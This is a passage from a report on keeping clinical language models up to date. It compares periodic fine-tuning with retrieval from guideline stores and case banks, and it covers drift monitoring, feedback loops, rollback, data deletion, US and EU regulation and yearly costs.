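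Fine-tuning may have lost partly because the training was poor, as it left Mistral and Qwen worse at predicting text. Pingua and colleagues give no scores for unadapted models answering without retrieval, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning helped at all. Retrieval may also have had an unfair advantage, because the team used MedQuAD for both the assessment and the retrieval store. If the store contained the reference answers, a model could have raised its BLEU score by copying them almost word for word.

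### What text scores miss

Patel and colleagues warn against treating similarity to a reference text as a measure of clinical correctness. As an invented example, suppose the reference answer is "There is no evidence of a clot in the left leg", and a model leaves out the word "no". All ten words of its answer appear in the reference, and they make up ten of the reference's 11 words. A score that combines these two shares is 95%. The correct answer "The scan shows the left leg is clear" gets only 42%.

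Scoring answers by how closely they match the approved wording is a bigger problem when medical advice changes, because an answer that gives last year's threshold in that wording can outscore one that gives the current threshold in different words.

Pingua and colleagues included one score designed to detect negation. Retrieval still scored higher than fine-tuning on it for Llama, Phi and Mistral, but lower for Gemma and Qwen.

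### Retrieval for models with medical training

In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) tested whether retrieval still helps when a model has already been fine-tuned on medicine. They gave 25 models 104 multiple-choice questions and compared their answers without retrieval to their answers with two kinds of retrieval from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference.

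Ordinary retrieval used a single round of searching. The multi-step method first reduced the question to its main clinical findings, then searched separately for evidence on each possible answer, rewording the search where necessary. It compiled the results into a report of the evidence for and against each option, which the model under test read before choosing an answer.

The four models with extra medical training averaged 67% accuracy without retrieval, 67% with ordinary retrieval and 75% with multi-step retrieval. Two were versions of MedGemma, which Google built from its general model Gemma 3. Comparing each with the Gemma 3 model of the same size helps separate the effect of medical training from that of retrieval.

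| Accuracy | From memory | Ordinary retrieval | Multi-step retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 46% | 53% | 62% |
| MedGemma, 4 billion weights | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 65% | 66% | 76% |
| MedGemma, 27 billion weights | 71% | 75% | 81% |

In the larger pair, the medically trained model scored six points higher than the general model without retrieval and five points higher with multi-step retrieval, so the gains from training and retrieval were nearly additive. In the smaller pair, the medical model's advantage shrank from ten points to four, perhaps because the reports supplied some of what the general model lacked. These differences amount to a few questions, and none of the four medical models improved significantly when Wind and colleagues tested each one individually.

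Some of the gain may have come from the other language models that helped prepare the reports rather than from the retrieved text. But the reports did contain useful evidence. A radiologist who answered 51% of the questions correctly without help answered 68% correctly after reading them.

The benefit also depended on the model and the questions. The six largest models, including GPT-5, did not gain significantly as a group. On a second set of 65 examination questions, average accuracy across all 25 models rose from 81% to 88%, but the medical models' gain was not significant.

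These results concern models whose general medical training gives them textbook knowledge. A model fine-tuned on one hospital's readmissions has learned something different, and the study does not show whether retrieved cases would improve its predictions.

### Fine-tuning the retriever

Fine-tuning can also improve the search instead of the model that writes the answers. In *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models*, Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) did this with 400,000 documents from University Hospital Essen in Germany. They split the documents into short passages and had a language model write questions that each passage could answer. They then trained an embedding model on about 8.8 million question-passage pairs to move each question's vector closer to that of its own passage and away from those of other passages.

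Mean average precision, which is 1 when every relevant passage ranks above every irrelevant one, rose from 0.14 to 0.27 in a search over 173,933 passages from many patients. The answers improved much less. When the search covered only one patient's documents, a similarity score for the answers rose from 0.778 to 0.781. A patient usually had fewer than 30 passages, and the original retriever already found most of the right ones.

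A better retriever could matter more for a case bank, where the search covers thousands of patients. But Arzideh and colleagues trained their retriever to find passages that answer a question, which is a different task from finding patients with a similar risk.

Their method could help refresh an ageing retriever because it needs only recent notes, not outcomes or clinician labels. The study does not test this use. The team split its notes from 2018 to 2023 by patient, so the training and test notes come from the same years. The generated questions would also need checking, since a physician who examined 200 of the pairs found faults in 24%. The researchers also warn that the retriever may have learned the hospital's own templates, in which case a new template could make its searches worse.

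### A diabetes system that uses both

*Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models* (He, Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a hybrid system built at West China Hospital in Chengdu to recommend tests and drugs for outpatients with diabetes. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune three models with eight or nine billion weights on records from January and February 2022, training them to predict the doctor's orders from the patient's details and history. They also connected the system to a store containing treatment guidelines, hospital protocols and a database of medical orders.

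Five endocrinologists rated recommendations for 300 patients seen in March 2022, without knowing which model had produced each recommendation. For the best model, fine-tuning raised the average rating for medication accuracy from 2.96 to 4.48 out of 5, and the average rating for usefulness from 3.44 to 4.78. At least one rater considered 32 of the 300 recommendations potentially risky.

He and colleagues did not compare versions with and without retrieval, so the ratings show the benefit of fine-tuning but not what retrieval added. One of their examples also raises doubts about the test. The input described a 68-year-old man with type 2 diabetes and high blood lipids at a follow-up visit. The fine-tuned model recommended 11 units of insulin a day, the exact dose the doctor had prescribed, although nothing in the input pointed to it. People with diabetes often return for repeat prescriptions,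 so the training data may have included an earlier visit by the same man. The model also left out the statin the doctor had prescribed for his blood lipids.

A model trained this way learns to order what the hospital's doctors ordered in early 2022. Testing it on patients from the following month cannot show whether it would follow a later guideline in the retrieval store over what it learned in training.

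### Why a fixed test says little about change

High accuracy on one fixed test does not guarantee high accuracy on another. *Stroke Diagnosis and Prediction Tool Using ChatGLM* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that diagnoses stroke from free-text records and reports of CT scans. According to Patel and colleagues, it correctly separated stroke from other conditions in 99.0% of cases from the original source, but in only 95.5% and 79.1% of cases in two groups of patients from elsewhere. On a second task, telling a blocked artery from a bleed, accuracy stayed above 97% even in the outside groups.

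Such a fall can happen even if strokes look the same in the new patients, because accuracy also depends on how many of the patients tested have had a stroke. Suppose a model recognises every stroke but correctly rules out stroke in only 60% of other patients. It would be 99% accurate where 97.5% of the patients tested have had a stroke, but 79% accurate where 48% have. The first group includes so few patients without a stroke that the model's errors on them barely lower its overall accuracy.

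The mix of patients at one hospital can change over time, just as it differs between hospitals, but most of these comparisons lack the years-long gap between training and testing that revealed Lang1's decline. Prabha and colleagues based their training answers, store and reference answers on the same set of materials, and Pingua and colleagues used a single fixed collection. In the diabetes study, the gap was at most a month.

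DriftMedQA compared the methods on changed advice, but with small models and invented changes. The surgical study would need only a modest addition to test real changes. Suppose surgeons revised 30 of the instructions for patients. The study could replace the affected pages in the retrieval store, retrain one copy of the fine-tuned model on the revised answers and leave another copy unchanged, then score questions about revised and unrevised instructions separately.

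The most informative comparison would test a hybrid that retrieves revised documents but was fine-tuned on the old ones. The original hybrid scored 96.7% on medical questions when its weights and documents agreed. After a revision they would disagree, and the fine-tuning that had helped the model could make it more likely to repeat the old instruction.

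## Observations of systems in use, and the rules for updating them

A hospital can test a model on live data by running it silently, so that it processes new records but nobody acts on its output. The readmission model NYUTron lost little accuracy in such a run, but a newer system for cancer patients scored far below its earlier results.

### A silent run on cancer notes

Immune checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that can cause the immune system to attack healthy organs. Doctors often record these side effects only in free text. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Mass General Brigham that reads notes for six of these side effects, including lung inflammation (pneumonitis). For each one, the system records whether it is current or past, how severe it is, whether the clinician attributed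 it to the drug, and how certain the clinician was.

The system uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with its weights unchanged. It runs the detection and grading steps three times each, and another call to the model settles disagreements. The team adapted it to the task by writing prompts, which they refined on 26 old notes, all from patients with pneumonitis.

On 263 other notes from patients treated between 2015 and 2024, the system's average F1 was at least 0.91 on every yes-or-no question, such as whether a side effect was present. The team then ran it silently on 884 new notes from May to July 2025. F1 was 0.72 for current events and 0.79 for past ones.

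The two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The earlier scores cover each question separately, while the later ones pool the questions about severity, cause and certainty. The earlier scores also average the F1 for notes with an event and the F1 for notes without one, which inflates the score when events are rare. Suppose that 44 of 884 notes mention a side effect, and a system finds 33 of them and wrongly flags 11 others. Its F1 is 0.75 for notes with the event and 0.99 for the rest, an average of 0.87. If the later scores count only notes with an event, part of the drop comes from this change in how F1 is calculated.

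Gallifant and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in note templates, terminology and the mix of patients, but they did not test this explanation. Scoring a fresh random sample of the older notes by the later method could test it. If the system did equally badly on those, the original test notes were probably easier.

The results for pneumonitis suggest that the prompts fitted the old notes too closely. Pneumonitis had one of the two highest detection scores in the first test but the lowest pooled score of the six conditions in the silent run. Even a system that has never been fine-tuned may go out of date if its prompts were refined on old notes.

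### When the vendor changes the model

A hospital that uses a vendor's hosted model does not control the weights. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, measured how much the answers can differ between versions. They used recorded follow-up calls to patients in a Chinese heart trial. A model answered five questions from each transcript, such as whether the patient had died, been in hospital or taken medication.

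On three dates, the researchers ran GPT-4 on the same 321 calls from one hospital, and they compared it with a seven-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned with LoRA. In the table, sensitivity is the share of real events that a model classified correctly, and specificity is the same share for non-events.

| | GPT-4, Sept 2023 | GPT-4, Jan 2024 | GPT-4, April 2025 | Fine-tuned local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
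| Agreement with human reviewers | 87.5% | 83.4% | 87.3% | 94.7% |
| Sensitivity | 96.1% | 94.7% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Specificity | 90.8% | 80.8% | 97.5% | 96.6% |

All the calls took place in 2022, so changes in patients or documentation cannot explain the differences. Overall agreement was almost the same at the first and last dates, so a hospital that tracked only that measure would have missed the change in the types of error. GPT-4 failed to recognise 3.9% of real events in 2023 and 8.3% in 2025, but it mistook far fewer non-events for events in 2025.

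Shi and colleagues describe these as three versions of GPT-4, so the comparison shows how versions differ, not how one version drifts. They conclude that their own model is more robust over time, but they report only one result for it. The team controls the servers that hold the model's weights, so repeating the test should give much the same answers. This is an advantage because any later change in performance must have another cause. However, it is not evidence that the model would handle calls from 2025 as well as calls from 2022, since the same answers may no longer suit new patients.

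A new version of a hosted model can also undermine retrieval. Guan and colleagues cite an evaluation in which GPT-4 became worse at following users' instructions over time. Many retrieval prompts rely on an instruction such as "answer only from the supplied guideline", so a model that follows instructions less reliably could revert to outdated advice even when the retrieval store is current.

Some vendors let customers request a specific model version, which prevents unannounced changes until the vendor retires it. A hospital can also keep a fixed set of old cases with known answers and run them every week. Because these inputs never change, a shift in the answers suggests that the model or its settings changed. Staff first need to run the set several times in one day to learn how many answers vary by chance. They should count missed events and false alarms separately.

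### How staff can notice drift

A fixed test set detects changes in the model but not in the patients. To detect changes in the patients, staff have to monitor live inputs, the model's outputs and, once they are known, patient outcomes.

Inputs are available immediately, and Guan and colleagues review many statistical tests for comparing new inputs with old ones. One is to train a classifier to tell last year's records from this month's. An AUROC near 0.5 means the records look alike, and a high AUROC means something has changed. In a study of software for diabetic eye disease, such a classifier detected changes in image quality and in patients' demographics and other illnesses better than traditional tests, but needed more data.

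This method can raise an alarm about a harmless change. A new note template makes this month's notes easy to distinguish from earlier ones, even if the readmission model's predictions are as accurate as before. The method can also miss a harmful change. When the diagnostic threshold in the earlier example fell from 140 to 130, the patients' records looked exactly the same.

Outputs are available just as quickly, and staff can track the average predicted risk, the share of patients flagged or the model's confidence in its answers. A change in any of these may reflect a change in the patients or in a hosted model. But a frozen model that receives the same kinds of record will produce the same kinds of estimate, even if patients' outcomes have changed. In the earlier example of home care, readmissions halved, while the model's average estimate fell only from 20% to 17%. Monitoring outputs would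 have shown a small improvement but not the large error in the estimates.

Staff can detect that error only from outcomes. With 1,000 discharges a month, the model in that example would predict about 174 readmissions, and the hospital would see 100. Chance would typically move the count by about 10, so one month of discharges is enough to show the problem, but staff have to wait another 30 days to learn whether the last patients were readmitted. For a ward with 100 discharges, the model would predict about 17 readmissions and staff would see 10, a difference that chance could almost explain.

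For smaller changes, it helps to add up the evidence from week to week. The cumulative sum method, which Guan and colleagues recommend for gradual shifts, can work like this:

new total = max(0, old total + observed count − expected count − allowance)

Suppose a hospital discharges 100 patients a week and expects 11 readmissions, but the true average has risen to 13. Chance moves the weekly count by about three, so a single week's count can't distinguish the rise from chance. With an allowance of 1, the total grows by about one a week on average. An alarm set at 12 would take roughly 11 weeks to sound, and if the average had not changed, it would sound by mistake about once every two years. A lower alarm level would detect the rise sooner but cause more false alarms.

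Checking calibration also requires outcome data. One system that Guan and colleagues describe updates its comparison of predicted and observed risks as outcomes arrive. When the error passes a limit, the system identifies the recent stretch of stable data suitable for recalibrating the model. This would help a hospital decide which cases to train on or keep in a case bank.

Treatment answers have no natural outcome label, so clinicians have to review a sample. They could review more after an input or output monitor raises an alarm. Another of the reviewed methods uses expert labels in this way. In a retrieval system, staff can also track which texts the search returns, how old they are and how closely they match. If the closest matches steadily get worse, the store may lack something that clinicians now ask about, or the retriever may be becoming outdated.

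Staff cannot tell from an alarm which update to make. Guan and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia risk model that failed at a new hospital. An analysis of causes traced the failure to different policies on who went to intensive care. New pneumonia guidelines or a reworded prompt would not obviously have corrected the failure.

Few research systems include such monitoring. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, surveyed 49 studies of systems in which a language model plans and carries out medical tasks. About 76% fully implemented the use of outside knowledge, but about 98% had no mechanism for detecting or correcting drift. The studies date from October 2023 to June 2025, and many describe prototypes, so hospitals may more carefully monitor the systems they use.

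### Predictions that change their own labels

Outcomes become misleading when staff act on the predictions. In the earlier example, phone calls from nurses cut the risk of readmission from 50% to 25%, so a model retrained on the results would underestimate the risk patients face without a call.

A case bank has the same problem, and it can set in sooner because new cases enter every month. Suppose that the hospital phones anyone with an estimated risk above 40%. At first, the bank contains only patients from before the programme, so the estimate is 50% and nurses phone everyone in the group. As patients who received a call enter the bank, the estimate falls. If s is the share of retrieved patients who had a call, the estimate is

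50% − 25% × s

Once s passes 40%, the estimate drops below 40% and the calls stop, even though the estimate fell only because earlier calls worked. Patients without a call then enter the bank, the estimate rises and the calls begin again. Over time, nurses would phone roughly 40% of these patients, and which ones got a call would depend on when they were discharged. Of 320 high-risk patients, about 128 would return, compared with 80 if everyone had a call.

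The retriever needs a record of the calls to show the model only patients who had none, but if the programme reaches everyone at high risk, the bank will contain no recent high-risk patients without a call. The hospital could leave a random 5% of the group without a call, which would provide 16 comparison cases from 320 patients but lead to about four readmissions that a call would have prevented. Sixteen cases are too few for precise estimates, and some hospitals would consider the additional readmissions unacceptable. The hospital could instead use cases from before the programme, but their outcomes gradually become out of date.

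A store of published guidelines avoids this loop, because local outcomes do not alter its contents.

Labels can also become misleading when people produce them with a model's help. In a randomised study by Gallifant and colleagues, 17 research staff reviewed 20 notes, some with the system's suggestions and some without. The suggestions cut the median time per note from 428 to 242 seconds. They also increased agreement between reviewers about the severity of current events, from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

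Accuracy rose much less. Across current and past events, reviewers graded severity correctly 84% of the time with suggestions and 80% without, a difference that could be due to chance. They became significantly better at recording whether the clinician blamed the drug. The most likely explanation is that reviewers moved towards the system's answers, including some wrong ones. Gallifant and colleagues warn of this risk but did not measure it.

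If a hospital trained the next model on such labels, or put them in a case bank, it would pass on the current model's mistakes. It would also overestimate the current model's accuracy if it used the labels for monitoring. Having people label a sample of notes without seeing any suggestions would help prevent both problems.

### Testing, undoing and auditing an update

Fine-tuning can change any answer, because every prompt passes through the new weights, so staff need to repeat the whole test, including tasks the update was not meant to affect.

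A change to a document store is easier to contain. If the model, retriever and instructions stay the same and the search returns the same passages for a question, the model receives an identical prompt, and its answer can differ only by chance. Staff can therefore run the search for every test question before and after the update, and check only the answers whose passages have changed. If a new sepsis guideline alters the results for 40 of 1,000 test questions, clinicians review those 40 answers. Staff need to rerun the search for all 1,000 questions rather than guess which will be affected, because a new document can displace passages on other topics, and some keyword searches recalculate how much each word counts whenever the store changes.

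| | New fine-tuned weights | Changed guideline store | New cases in a case bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can change | Any answer | Answers with different passages in the prompt | Estimates with different cases in the prompt |
| How to undo it | Load the previous weights | Restore the previous documents | Exclude cases added after a chosen date |
| What a log can show | The version of the weights and its training set | The passages that the model received | The past patients that the model received |

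Undoing an update is quick only if the hospital has saved everything that affects the answer. For retrieval, that means the documents, their vectors, the retriever, the prompt and the model version. With a hosted model, a hospital can return to the previous version only while the vendor still offers it. Restoring an old guideline store may also be dangerous, because it could bring back a drug recommendation that a medical society has withdrawn for safety reasons. In that case, it is better to switch off answers on that topic.

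Retrieval also leaves a more useful record. After a wrong answer, staff can check the passages in the prompt to see whether the error came from the search or the model. The record doesn't prove that the model relied on a passage, since even strong models sometimes misapply a guideline included in the prompt. With fine-tuning, staff can identify which weights produced an answer and which cases went into training, but they usually can't trace the answer to particular cases.

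### Removing one patient's data

A hospital may have to remove a patient's data because the patient withdraws consent or staff included the record by mistake. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions that can cover medical records and research.

To remove a patient from a case bank, staff delete the patient's text and its vector, and the next search can no longer find them. Staff also have to delete copies in backups, in saved versions of the bank, and in logs of prompts that included this patient as an example for someone else's case. The saved versions that make it easy to undo or audit an update therefore make deletion harder.

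Deleting a patient's records from the training set does not remove their influence on weights already trained. The sure way to remove it is to retrain without those records. With LoRA, this may be manageable, because the base model was not trained on the hospital's cases and the team has to replace only the small update. If the hospital instead continues training the same update every year, it has to return to the last version trained before the patient's records were added and repeat every later step without them. For a model such as Lang1, whose original training included hospital notes, removal could mean repeating that much larger training run.

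Researchers have developed methods, known as machine unlearning, that are faster than retraining and adjust the weights to reduce the influence of chosen records, but verifying that no influence remains is difficult. A hospital that expects many deletions therefore has a reason to keep identifiable cases in a retrieval store rather than in the weights.

### US rules on clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Some software that supports clinicians' decisions does not. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that such software must meet to fall outside the definition:

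- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works from medical information, such as patient records, studies and guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It allows the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, instead of relying primarily on the software.

FDA issued the current text of its clinical decision support software guidance on January 29, 2026, replacing a version published on January 6. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) discusses the January 6 version and describes helpful clarifications but no fundamental deregulation.

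A system that answers ward staff's treatment questions from guidelines could meet all four criteria. FDA recommends that such software identify its sources, for example by giving a guideline's date or version, and that developers keep the information up to date. For such software, adding a new guideline to the document store follows this recommendation and does not by itself require a submission. Fine-tuning the model would not require one either if the software still met the criteria, but the developer would have more to explain. FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm and what data they used, and fine-tuning changes all of these.

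Whether software counts as a device depends on how it is used. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning, so a sepsis alarm is a device. A question about glucose targets in intensive care may or may not be urgent, depending on the patient. The exclusion also does not cover software that gives recommendations to patients, so it would not cover a system like Prabha and colleagues' adviser for people recovering from surgery.

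Risk estimates are harder to classify. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from familiar measurements, or deaths within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant. It does regulate software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. An estimate of readmission within 30 days is closer to the first group, but a clinician would still need to be able to review its basis, which is difficult when the estimate comes from a model with billions of weights.

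A case bank might make that review easier, because the software can display the similar patients. One of FDA's examples of non-device software compares a patient's daily steps with those of similar people in a database. But FDA also expects software to use information from well-understood and accepted sources, such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. It is unclear whether the raw outcomes of 20 patients from the same hospital would count as such a source.

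### Planned changes to US devices

If the software is a device, its manufacturer must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission in advance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer with such a plan does not need a new application for each change the plan covers.

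FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The first describes each intended change. The second sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release it, with pass marks set in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks. The current version, from 2025, keeps these parts.

Fine-tuning on new cases fits this arrangement well. In the 2024 text, FDA names as a suitable change retraining on new data from the same intended population, with the same type of input. A manufacturer could plan to retrain a readmission model every year and release the new version only if it passed certain tests. Releasing a version that failed would deviate from the plan. FDA would then generally regard the device as adulterated and misbranded, and could seize it or seek an injunction.

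The fit is less obvious for a document store. FDA lists three types of suitable change: changes to measured performance, to the device's inputs, and to certain aspects of its use, such as use in a particular subgroup of patients. A new guideline could belong to the first type if it makes the answers more accurate, or to the second if the guideline counts as an input. The basic test is the effect of the change, whichever component the manufacturer alters, so a revised dose in a document could matter as much as new weights. But FDA also recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific, testable changes, and nobody can specify a guideline that has not been written yet. The manufacturer could instead specify which medical societies' guidelines it will accept, who checks them and which tests must follow.

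FDA asks manufacturers to state whether changes are automatic and whether they differ between sites. A case bank that takes in local patients every month could change automatically and differently at each site. FDA will consider plans for automatic changes but regards them as more complex, and suggests limiting how far the changes can go. A manufacturer might, for example, fix the types of patient that the bank can include and stop the updates if calibration worsens.

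If a device uses a hosted language model and the vendor replaces that model, the device may change in a way that its plan does not cover. The manufacturer would need a contract that fixes the model version, or at least enough notice to test the new one. The guidance is also written for manufacturers, so it gives less help to a hospital that builds software for its own patients.

### EU rules on high-risk systems

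The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI software that is a medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. That covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Its high-risk requirements do not apply to these devices before August 2027.

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn in use are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. This provision resembles the American plan, and neither the Act nor the American rules explicitly distinguish new weights from new documents.

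It is unclear how the provision applies to retrieval, because the Act does not define what it means for a system to continue to learn. A case bank changes a model's estimates as new outcomes arrive, which looks like learning, but the weights stay fixed. This matters because the Act also requires providers of systems that continue to learn to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A case bank can create such a loop without any training. A provider would be safest to describe its updates to the case bank in the first assessment and to treat the feedback rule as binding.

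A hospital can take on these duties without intending to. Under the Act, an organisation that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider and is responsible for its compliance. Fine-tuning a purchased model on local cases or connecting it to the hospital's own case bank could count as a substantial modification if the original assessment did not allow for it.

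## What retraining and retrieval cost

Fine-tuning costs a hospital money mainly when it updates its model, while retrieval also adds a little to the cost of every answer. The cheaper option therefore depends on how often the model needs updating and how many answers the hospital wants from it.

| | Periodic fine-tuning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Recent labelled cases, after a wait for outcomes | Current guidelines, or recent labelled cases |
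| Computing | A training run for each update | Indexing, and extra tokens in every prompt |
| Testing | The whole test set after each update | Search tests after each change to the store, then a review of the affected answers |
| Staff | Engineers who prepare data and train the model | Curators who add and withdraw texts |
| Speed | No added delay | A search and a longer prompt before each answer |

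Only a guideline store avoids the cost of labels. A case bank needs them just as fine-tuning does, with the same wait for outcomes.

### Labels and tests

Readmission labels come from hospital records and cost little. When someone has to read a note to label it, the cost depends heavily on the reader's pay. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, reviewers took an average of 2.5 minutes per note, which cost $0.63–$0.83 at a research assistant's pay, compared with $0.03 for a language model. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* values a US radiologist's time at about $284 an hour, based on a 2024 pay survey. At that rate, 2.5 minutes would cost about $12.

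Some records take much longer. According to *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, doctors spent about 1,025 hours extracting data on 1,336 breast cancer cases, or 46 minutes per case. When a language model did the extraction, a different set of 1,734 cases took about 96 physician-hours and $260 in fees.

Language models can also label training data for smaller models. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, tested this on radiology reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital. The task was to find phrases that rule out a finding, such as "no evidence of dissection". They estimated that labelling 4,200 reports by hand would take 63 to 126 hours. Labelling them with GPT-5.3 Chat cost about 1.8 cents per report, or $76 in total, and fine-tuning a small model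 on those labels cost $0.37. Models trained on human labels still scored higher, by about 0.04 in F1 with few training reports and 0.02 with many.

Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, found almost no loss on a different task. GPT-4o labelled 2,000 real head-scan reports by whether they described new or old bleeding. The team used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion weights, on those labels. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.667 to 0.845, compared with 0.850 for GPT-4o. But when GPT-4o both wrote and labelled the training reports, the fine-tuned models did no better than the original Gemma.

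Labelling with a language model makes it cheaper to update a model after a change in note style, because the hospital can have its newest reports labelled within hours. After a change in diagnostic rules, the hospital would need to add the new rule to the labelling model's prompt. A language model cannot label readmissions, because the note does not record whether the patient later came back.

Hospitals still need human labels for testing. Three radiologists each read the 100 reports in Mansuri and colleagues' test set. Assuming two minutes per reading, the labels would cost about $2,800 at $284 an hour, not counting time spent resolving disagreements. Running the model on the test cases costs much less. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) puts the cost of one GPT-5 run over 1,514 notes at a little more than $40. The test set also has to include recent cases, so hospitals must pay for some new labels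 with every round of testing, whichever method they use.

*OpenMed NER* (2025) suggests that hospitals can swap in new LoRA updates, each about 20 megabytes, without revalidating the whole base model. Staff don't have to revalidate the base model for use on its own, but they still have to test it together with each new update.

Using a model without further training still takes engineering work. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy* describes a system that uses prompts to find patients with an inflammatory disease of the oesophagus. The system took 60 to 80 hours to develop, including about 20 hours refining the prompts.

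### What a training run costs

Jiang and colleagues report that pretraining the one-billion-weight Lang1 from scratch cost $180,000, which is separate from the cost of keeping a model current. The money paid for 64 high-end graphics processors (GPUs) for about 30 days, or 46,080 GPU-hours at about $3.90 each.

Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned on eight GPUs and do not report the cost, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Pretraining processed 314.5 billion tokens, while the largest readmission fine-tuning run processed 742 million, or 0.24% as many. At the same speed and price as pretraining, that run would cost about $425. Short trial runs to choose the learning rate would add a little more.

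Other teams report similarly modest computing needs. In *OpenMed NER*, further training on medical text followed by fine-tuning for a task took under 12 hours on one GPU. Mansuri and colleagues estimate that their method would fit on a consumer GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory.

Pretraining can still pay for itself if it produces a small model that is cheap to run. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) estimates the break-even point by counting arithmetic operations:

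training operations = 6 × weights × training tokens

operations in use = 2 × weights × tokens processed

The paper compared a clinical model with 770 million weights, pretrained on 38 billion tokens, with an existing general model that had three billion weights and similar accuracy. The smaller model would recover the cost of its pretraining after processing about 40 billion tokens, or roughly two and a half years of notes at one large Florida health system. This calculation excludes labels, staff and fine-tuning. The paper says fine-tuning may need repeating if staff change how they write notes.

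A small trained model can also save time. *Cross-Lingual Clinical Annotation Projection as Constrained Text Generation* (2026) compares ways of transferring labels from a clinical text to its translation. A small specialised model took two to four hours to train, then processed each document in about 0.1 seconds, compared with 6.5 seconds for a large cloud model. The time saved matched the training time after 1,118 to 2,236 documents.

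These studies report the cost or duration of single projects. None reports what a hospital spent on repeated updates over several years, so anyone estimating the yearly cost has to make assumptions about staff costs.

### A yearly bill for one hospital

The two yearly costs are

fine-tuning = cycles × (labels + computing + revalidation + engineering)

retrieval = upkeep + queries × extra tokens × price per token

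Both formulas leave out reading the new patient's note and writing the answer, which the hospital pays for under either method.

Suppose a hospital wants readmission estimates and is choosing between fine-tuning a model twice a year and adding new patients to a case bank every month. The token price comes from Anthropic's *Claude Platform* as of late November 2026. Every other figure in the table is an assumption.

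| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting and checking labels | $3,000 per cycle | Assumed: 40 hours at $75 |
| Computing, with trial runs | $1,000 per cycle | Assumed |
| Revalidation by clinicians | $8,000 per cycle | Assumed: 40 hours at $200 |
| Engineering | $8,000 per cycle | Assumed: 80 hours at $100 |
| Fine-tuning cycles | 2 per year | Assumed |
| Adding cases and testing the bank | $18,000 per year | Assumed: 5 engineer-hours and 5 clinician-hours a month, at the rates above |
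| Running the index | $2,000 per year | Assumed |
| Extra tokens per query | 10,000 | Assumed: 20 past cases of 500 tokens |
| Input price, Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 per million tokens | Published price |

Fine-tuning costs $20,000 per cycle, or $40,000 a year. Retrieval costs $20,000 a year in upkeep, plus 10,000 × $4 / 1,000,000 = $0.04 per query. The number of queries at which the two cost the same is

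($40,000 − $20,000) / $0.04 = 500,000 a year

If the hospital discharges 40,000 patients a year (assumed) and makes one estimate for each, the extra tokens cost $1,600. Retrieval costs $21,600 in total, a little over half the cost of fine-tuning. If the hospital instead updated an estimate every hour for each of 500 inpatients (assumed), it would make about 4.4 million queries a year. The extra tokens would cost about $175,000, and fine-tuning would be much cheaper.

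The cost comparison also depends heavily on how often the model needs updating, and therefore on how fast it goes out of date. With one fine-tuning cycle a year, fine-tuning costs $20,000, the same as retrieval's upkeep, so retrieval is never cheaper. With four cycles, the break-even point rises to 1.5 million queries.

A fine-tuned model also needs a computer to run on. Mansuri and colleagues spread the price of a GPU over 12,000 working hours, add electricity and divide by an estimated 4,500 reports an hour. Assuming a $9,000 GPU, this gives less than 0.02 cents per report. However, the hospital's 40,000 discharge notes a year would use the GPU for only about nine hours. If the hospital bought it for this task alone and replaced it after three years, it would pay $3,000 a year, or 7.5 cents per note. That would raise the break-even point from 500,000 to 575,000 queries.

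### Cheaper models and caching

A cheaper model lowers the cost of the extra tokens, so the hospital can make more queries before fine-tuning costs less than retrieval. Caching can have the same effect, because the provider stores the processed opening of a prompt and charges less when later prompts begin with the same text.

The closest matches differ from patient to patient, so caching does not help with them. But a random sample of recent cases, included to show the current readmission rate, can be reused for every patient, so it can be cached. If we assume that 16 of the 20 cases form such a sample and four are close matches, 8,000 of the 10,000 extra tokens are cacheable. The table uses Anthropic's prices and the staff costs assumed above.

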